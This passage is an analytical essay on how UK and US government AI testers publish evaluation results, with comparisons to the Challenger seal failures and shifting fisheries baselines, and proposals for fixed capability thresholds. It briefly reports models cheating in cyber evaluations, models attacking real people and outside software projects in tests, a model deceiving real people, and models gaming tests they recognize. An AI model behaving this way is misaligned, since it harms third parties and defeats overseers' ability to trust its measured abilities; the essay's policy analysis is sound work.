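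The 2026 posts name their models and usually give the token limit and the number of attempts. They are less clear about versions, as the unexplained change in GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" showed. Readers who want a series of results also have to assemble it from posts written for different purposes, some about skill and others about misbehavior.

#### The second edition

UK AISI promised regular editions of the trends report but listed no second edition among its posts as of 25 November 2026. It never specified an interval, and an annual edition would not be due until mid-December, so it has not yet broken the promise.

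Some of the series have continued in other forms. The institute published a new doubling time for cyber tasks in May and a new estimate of the open models' lag in July. But none of the titles or summaries on its list for 2026 announces new figures for biology questions, hour-long software tasks or simplified self-replication. The public values for those subjects still come from the first edition, which covers models released up to October 2025. If abilities in those subjects grew as fast as the cyber time horizon, doubling every 4.7 months, the frontier in December 2026 would be well ahead of the public record:

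$$2^{14/4.7}\approx7.9$$

Models would be handling tasks about eight times as long as those in the published figures. Outsiders cannot tell whether biology and self-replication capabilities have grown more slowly, or whether the tests have saturated.

### The American record

The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026. These are the reports on particular models that it or its predecessor has published:

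| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (with the UK) | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK) | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | China |
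| After August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

Five of the eight reports had appeared when the center announced its count of more than 40 evaluations. If each report covers one evaluation, the public had seen at most about one in eight. The share could be somewhat larger if some reports cover several. All the reports after 2024 are about Chinese models.

This is partly a matter of policy. NIST (2026) listed tracking US-China competition and promoting the adoption of American AI among the center's focus areas in March. The start of the Chinese series fits these aims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

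Access is probably just as important. The recent Chinese models are open, so the center can download most of them, run them on its own servers and publish the results without asking anyone. It tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. The public record therefore contains the most information about the models that the government could test without permission.

The center's reports on Chinese models include American models as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores on nine benchmarks, with error bars, for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Someone building a baseline for American models can collect these figures, which on this test are better documented than most British ones. But the center publishes them only when a Chinese release prompts a report. They don't include what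 the center found when it tested the American models in their own right, or what it told their developers.

The tests have also changed quickly. Only four of the eight benchmarks in the Kimi K2 Thinking report remained in the table for DeepSeek V4 Pro less than five months later. The points scale still connects the old tests to the new ones. However, the DeepSeek V4 Pro report printed the overall points with their intervals, while the GLM-5.2 report shows them only in charts, so readers have to estimate the July figures.

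### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the main points. The directive came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind it. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

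White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". Her statement neither confirmed nor denied a pause. The White House and the center did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter, which his office published, he asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that the center's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models lets businesses avoid unsafe models. He also endorsed a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), so he was asking for openness alongside classified work.

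If the pause happened, the timing of the reports on Chinese models shows little sign of it. The center released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, eleven weeks after its DeepSeek V4 Pro report. Earlier gaps had been about ten and twenty weeks. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came later in the year. The center has also kept publishing guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI model compared with other tools, and invited comments until February 2027.

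Officials may have lifted the directive, it may have applied only to American models, or the Journal's sources may have overstated it. The published record doesn't show which is true. No report on an American model has come out since June, but none had come out in the eighteen months before June either, so the directive can't be the main reason for the lack of reports.

The new classified process matters more. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* quoted an official in August saying that the voluntary framework for reviewing models was finished on time, but the White House would not say whether it would be made public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

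### Why testers keep results secret

The usual reasons for secrecy are misuse, commercial confidentiality and contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. These reasons don't all justify withholding the same information.

Publishing the tasks carries most of the risk of misuse, because a detailed test of whether a model can help recover a virus is partly a guide to recovering one. Publishing the scores is much less dangerous, although criminals could use a high hacking score to choose a model. Oddly, the American center has been most open about models whose safeguards nobody can repair. It reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused a request in ten exploit-building tasks. The defense of publishing this is that Z.ai can't recall the model, so a warning is the most useful thing a tester can still provide.

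Commercial confidentiality matters most before a launch, when a developer that lends out an unfinished model doesn't want competitors to learn its scores or release date. After the launch, outsiders are testing the model anyway, so there is less reason for secrecy, except about trade secrets such as how the safety filters work. In a voluntary system, officials may still reasonably worry that an embarrassing report will make a company less willing to cooperate next time.

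Contamination is a strong reason to hide the questions, as the center does with PortBench, but a model can't learn the answers from a table of scores.

Testers have good reason to keep the tasks secret, and to keep information about unreleased models secret for a time. They have much less reason to withhold the scores of released models. The remaining argument for doing so is national security. A rival government might learn which abilities worry American officials, and a developer that knew the threshold for government review could aim just below it.

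### What secrecy costs

Without a published scale, outsiders can't compare a new model's test results with earlier ones. When the government intervened over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar told PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that it was the first known case of Washington effectively telling a leading company to shut a model off. He added that few specifics were public. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether Fable 5 was much easier to misuse than earlier models or whether officials had become stricter. If officials became more lenient, the government could accept a result it would have refused a year earlier without the public knowing.

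Secrecy also hurts the testers, because it keeps outsiders from catching their mistakes. Brand and Lambert could object to three of the center's benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation only because the center had published separate results for each benchmark. Nobody outside government can raise such objections about the classified cyber benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

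### Publishing part of the record

Governments can provide most of the benefit without full disclosure, most simply by delaying publication. The two governments published their 2024 results within four weeks of each model's release. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best cyber time horizon grows about 16% in one month and 56% in three, but almost sixfold in a year. A delay of a month or two would therefore protect a launch and still give readers a fairly current picture. Results on safeguards could wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, as is common with security flaws in ordinary software. The UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre began exploring that approach for AI in 2025.

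Testers can also publish their scale while keeping the tasks private. The US center already comes close to this. Eight of the nine benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 table are public, all but PortBench, so outsiders can rerun those eight and check the results. The UK institute could publish a table of every released model it has tested, with a score, an error estimate and the suite version, without disclosing any questions. The US center could also publish every model's points each time it refits its scale.

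The UK institute's basic cyber tasks are now saturated, and publishing the harmless ones would let outsiders examine how the early part of the series worked. The institute could no longer use them as secret anchors, but saturated tasks make poor anchors anyway.

Another approach is to let outsiders use a test without seeing it. NIST is starting a program that gives researchers a "sequestered" testbed, a closed environment for evaluation. It will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). One of the center's outside partners, the data company Scale, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October, meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Partners like Scale add public measures, but a new measure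 starts a new series, so it can't show how much models have changed since 2023.

For the classified benchmark, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The assessment would take extra time and staff. Such an assessor could also announce each year whether the test or the threshold had changed, without disclosing either.

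A simpler safeguard would be for the testers to publish a cryptographic hash of the test and threshold when they adopt them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders would learn nothing about the contents, but they would see when the hash changed and could ask why. Someone with clearance would still have to confirm that the testers had used that file, and correcting a typo would change the hash just as loosening the threshold would.

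## Setting limits in advance and acting on them

People may get used to test results even if an evaluator keeps its measure steady and publishes every score. In the best-documented case, NASA engineers recorded damage to a part of the space shuttle for more than four years and used those records to justify continuing to fly with the damage.

### The seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into the first, or primary, ring of one joint.

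Diane Vaughan reconstructed what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found the same sequence repeatedly. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, and NASA formally recorded it. The engineers then studied the damage and found a reason to think the joint would hold. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the flight became part of the evidence for accepting the risk when the next sign appeared.

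| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on one primary ring | Engineers cut into rings by hand to imitate the damage, and the rings still sealed |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings, up to 0.040 inches | Engineers calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches. Rings with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in tests, so flights continued |
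| 15th, January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary ring after the coldest launch so far | Reviewers accepted the risk because the exposure to gas was brief and there was a second ring |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on one primary ring, and damage to the ring behind it | NASA imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it for every flight that followed |

The original limit allowed no O-ring erosion. By 1984 the limit was 0.090 inches, based on studies of the damage. The reasoning in January 1985 was even weaker because it relied on the second O-ring to seal, although NASA had concluded in December 1982 that it could not count on this.

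The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, disputed that these tests showed a safety margin. Erosion had gone about a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and some officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The beam was not supposed to crack, so the crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something, and they can learn little from the remaining two-thirds about how the crack will grow.

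On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the booster joint's temperature on the January 1985 flight. NASA managers asked for data to support that limit. The engineers had little, because a warm flight had also shown joint damage, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The next morning a joint leaked, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

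The engineers had compared only the flights with damage, and those showed no clear pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four of the colder launches.

Vaughan doesn't think NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Most of them followed the rules, filled in the forms and believed the risk was acceptable. They had a long and honest record, and they interpreted it in good faith.

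They also read too much into it. Suppose every flight had the same chance $p$ of disaster. The largest $p$ that would still give 24 safe flights in a row 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/24}\approx12\%$$

The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last couldn't rule out a risk of one in nine per flight. Even that figure assumes that the 25th flight was like the others, but its joints were about 25 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. AI developers have fewer past releases to judge from, and each new model is designed to differ from the last. By the same formula, eight releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 31% per release.

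### Fish that nobody remembered

The biologist Daniel Pauly's one-page essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes another way the sense of normal can shift. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural state and measures later losses from there. The stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, so those scientists measure from a lower level. Nobody has to defend the total loss because most of it goes unnoticed.

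Pauly's remedy was to take old stories seriously. He mentions a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting caught in his nets. A scientist who had never heard of tuna in those waters would think a sea without them was normal.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest.

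The UK institute could have the same problem. Its technical staff has more than tripled since it published its first test results in May 2024. Even if nobody has left, over two-thirds of the staff arrived after that. For many of them, models that can carry out long cyberattacks have been normal since they joined.

### A record cures only one of these

Someone who starts following the results of successive models partway through sees only the rise since then, not the full rise since the first model. If scores climb from 10% to 50% in steps of five points, a person who joins at 35% sees 15 of the 40 points. A record can show them the other 25 if it goes back to the first model and the old scores are still comparable with the new ones.

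NASA's problem is harder to cure. Let $L_n$ be the highest result that people are prepared to accept after $n-1$ generations. If no disaster follows and nobody objects, the latest result becomes acceptable too:

$$L_{n+1}=\max(L_n,\,x_n)$$

After enough generations, $L$ is the highest result so far. The UK institute uses the same formula to draw its trend line, so its chart of what the best models can do could also serve as a chart of what everyone has tolerated. Nothing in the chart distinguishes the two.

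A record makes the sliding visible to anyone who checks, but stopping it requires somebody to write down a value of $L$ before seeing $x_n$, along with a rule about who may change it. NASA had such a limit after July 1985, the launch constraint, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it himself, and he did so flight after flight.

One reason to decide in advance is the "evidence dilemma" described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Agreeing beforehand which test result is enough to act on doesn't remove the dilemma, but it means officials settle it before they face a finished product with a launch date.

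### Who sets the limits for AI

Neither government's testers pass or fail models. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, quotes the UK institute's view that the science is "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. The institute thinks tests can still check developers' claims and push developers to improve. There is a good argument for not certifying models, because a pass from a government body would be very valuable in marketing, and a model could earn one by behaving well in a narrow set of tests that it recognized as tests.

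The AI Security Institute still takes this position two years later, although it is more worried. On 12 October 2026 it wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It proposed to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but did not seek to mandate anything.

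AI companies have set most of the existing limits themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set limits, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company will have in place if a model reaches it.

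OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber skills, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal", in the words of an OpenAI post from before the release of GPT-6 Astra. This second condition is unusually testable for a policy of this kind, and Zero Energy is close to a direct test of it, because the institute gave the models one objective and a hardened network.

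#### A limit that moved

OpenAI has also changed what happens when a model reaches the limit. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the company could not develop a model further if it still rated Critical after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before release, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

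A new clause in the 2025 version also says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. The stated reason is that such a release would already have raised the baseline risk in the world, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. The company promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

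The reasoning has some merit, because restricting one more model protects few people if a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere. But the clause builds in Pauly's syndrome, because the company measures risk against the industry's current level. If two companies both have such a clause and each stays only slightly stricter than the other's weakest release, both can keep loosening their limits without breaking their promises.

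In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, and wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warned could weaken safety standards across the industry.

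Some commitments had weakened between versions of the policies without a clear justification. The companies mostly published no list of changes, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The researchers proposed stating the tolerance explicitly so that people can see when somebody loosens it. They scored what the policies contain, though, and a company with a vague policy may still be careful in practice.

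### What followed the results

#### GPT-5.6, June 2026

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of its "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the UK institute's "The Last Ones" range, so repeated testing may have helped make Mythos the point of comparison.

Axios does not name a test or score as the trigger for the request. Officials had previewed GPT-5.6, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Commerce Department had also just acted against Anthropic's models over their safeguards, and the executive order from earlier that month had promised a testing process that did not yet exist. Any of these could have led to the request without a British or American test result. OpenAI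 had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so Anthropic's case was probably not the only cause.

"Mythos-like" is also a poor limit because it compares one model with another and becomes ordinary as soon as several models qualify. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and Astra solved a network that Sol never broke into. Better safeguards may have satisfied officials in the meantime, or officials may have got used to models of this strength. Outsiders can't tell which, because officials had published no condition for lifting the June restriction.

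#### The rating of Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on its own automated tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, as the 2025 framework allows.

The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model within about a week and announced a rating of Critical. On 1 December the institute published its results and, as Constantin reported, said they supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The test did not stop or delay the release, as far as the public record shows, and neither organization has described any resulting change to the safeguards.

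Confirmation is still useful because a company has commercial reasons to argue that its model falls just short of the top level, and it will find this harder to do when a government body has watched the model break into a hardened network in all twelve attempts.

#### The advice to British organizations

The clearest consequences of the British series have come through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on protecting computer systems. In spring 2026, AISI and the NCSC wrote a joint post on how defenders could use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* tied the post directly to the institute's recent research on attack simulations, so the tests played at least some part in it.

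NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the same day as the Zero Energy results. The NCSC had reviewed the design of the range, and the timing was plainly coordinated. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a summary from the company's news desk, reports that the NCSC thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, and that organizations may need to review risks they had accepted as manageable. The NCSC wants them to take whatever they can off the internet and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also wants them to replace or remove systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor.

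The NCSC treats the acceptance of a risk as temporary and asks people to reconsider it. This is the reverse of normalization at NASA, where reviewers treated their earlier acceptance of a risk as a reason to accept it again.

The NCSC had reasons beyond the test for its advice, and fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out that only the speed it calls for is new. Four weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could now find weaknesses that organizations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By 24 November the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses attackers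 were using were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). With that evidence, the agency would probably have told people to patch faster even if the institute had never built Zero Energy.

The NCSC expects abilities comparable to those seen in the test to reach open models during 2027, based on the institute's estimate of how far those models trail the frontier. KBY Technologies gives the lag as four to six months, which suggests January to March 2027 if counted from the September release of GPT-6 Astra, or March to May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra. Calculating such a date requires a series of tests in which one evaluator measured open and closed models on the same tasks.

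The NCSC called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards, but denied that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organization. The NCSC's advice isn't binding, and in early December it was too recent to know how many organizations would follow it.

#### The institute's own tests

After models attacked real people in the July 2026 test, the UK's AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made three promised changes. On 1 October it described those changes as the first phase of the work.

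Here a result clearly did cause an action. It is also the easiest case, because the institute had full control over the activity it stopped. The limit came only after the breach, and the institute judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, as NASA had done with some of the same trouble. Still, it published the conditions before it knew when it could meet them, and it suspended the tests for about two months.

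### Arguments for and against relying on repeated tests

Supporters of repeated testing can point out that Claude Mythos Preview's first success on "The Last Ones" was news in April 2026, and that by December two models had solved a much harder network. AISI could cite both successes in its short post introducing the Zero Energy results and call the change a rapid advance. Without the April result for comparison, Zero Energy would have been one impressive demonstration among many.

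Testing also shows when models have surprised the experts. The institute's head publicly admitted that Zero Energy had fallen much sooner than expected, so the institute cannot easily claim later that the result was normal. If evaluators published a forecast before each test, readers could check how often models beat it, and a run of forecasts that were too low would show that the experts' sense of what is normal lags behind the models. So far the institute has mostly disclosed its expectations after the tests, when they are harder to check.

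Finally, the tester has no product to defend. NASA had built its schedule around the shuttle and Thiokol wanted to keep its contract, but the UK institute sells nothing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute also fills a gap, since seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on involving internal auditors.

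The July incident is the best evidence against all this, because the institute had all these advantages and still did not revisit its old decision about internet access in time. Companies and ministers know the figures less well, so they are even less likely to revisit their own decisions.

The first serious argument against repeated testing is that the reports might make people complacent. Between April and October 2026, UK AISI reported that a first and then a second model had completed an attack simulation, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, that models had acted against real people, and that one model attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than its predecessors. Any one of these findings would have been startling in 2024, but readers may start to treat them as routine when they arrive every few weeks, each with a calm summary and a list of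 caveats.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The NCSC's language became more urgent in December, after more than half a year of such posts, and the June restriction on GPT-5.6 came two months after the first Mythos results. Reports might make the public less concerned and still alarm the specialists who act on them. Publishing the first result in the series beside the latest one makes it harder to see the new result as a small step, and a table showing which agreed limits a model has crossed would make it harder still.

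The other worry is that the evaluator will go easy on the companies. The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access depends on the developers' goodwill. They write that this way of working has been under threat. An evaluator in that position might soften its wording, delay a bad result or avoid a test that would embarrass a company, even if nobody told it to.

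The institute's published reports from 2026 don't look softened. In September, while its access to new American models was in doubt, it reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside projects, and in October it published a detailed account of how Claude Mythos 5 had deceived real people. The companies that made these models are among its main partners. But an evaluator would soften its findings mostly by leaving things out, and outsiders can't tell which reports were never written. A legal right of access would help, because the evaluator would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for every test. So would a rule requiring the institute to publish a report, by a fixed date, on every model it tests, because a missing report would then be easy to notice.

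### Proposals to attach consequences

Some consequences already exist in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

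Both laws rely on limits that the companies write themselves, which gives companies a reason to keep those limits vague. A promise to pause at a precise test score is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Fining companies for breaking their own rules therefore works only if someone else requires those rules to be clear.

In the United States, the Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with the president in September.

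The standards concern how a company controls its own work, and nothing public so far ties them to a test result. They could still help, because an outside auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework when a model crossed a threshold. Outsiders now have to trust the company on this. At NASA, such an auditor might have asked why the agency had to waive the same launch restriction for every flight.

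Bills in Congress go further. The three most significant had not become law as of early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
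| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Testers now lack the power to block a model, but having that power would not by itself set a limit. If a regulator decides after each test whether a model is "dangerous", its standards will loosen along with everyone else's, because the models it approved last year will be used to justify approving the next. Schiff's approval requirement at least forces someone to sign each decision, but a signature alone isn't enough, since NASA's managers signed every waiver.

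A workable rule would probably pair a result with a required response, as SaferAI recommends. For example, if a model with its safeguards off breaks into a hardened range in more than half its runs, the developer would have to show that experts can't get past those safeguards within a fixed number of hours. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be enough to meet the first condition, since the 95% interval for the true success rate starts at about 74%. This rule would have applied to GPT-6 Astra but not to GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither side could have argued about whether Astra was "Mythos-like".

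The limit also has to sit below the level that people actually fear, because models improve between tests. If the dangerous time horizon is $H^*$, the horizon doubles every $T$ months and the response takes $d$ months to put in place, the limit should be no higher than

$$L=\frac{H^*}{2^{d/T}}$$

With the UK institute's doubling time of 4.7 months and a response that takes six months, the limit is about 41% of $H^*$. An official who relied on the older estimate of eight months would set it at 59%, about 44% too high, which is a practical reason to keep the trend line up to date.

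Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold before those measures took effect. Congress could hardly write a sensible limit into the bill now, so it would have to leave the number to the regulator. The bill could still require the regulator to make any changes to the limit in public, give reasons for them, and not make them while a model that exceeds the limit is waiting for approval.
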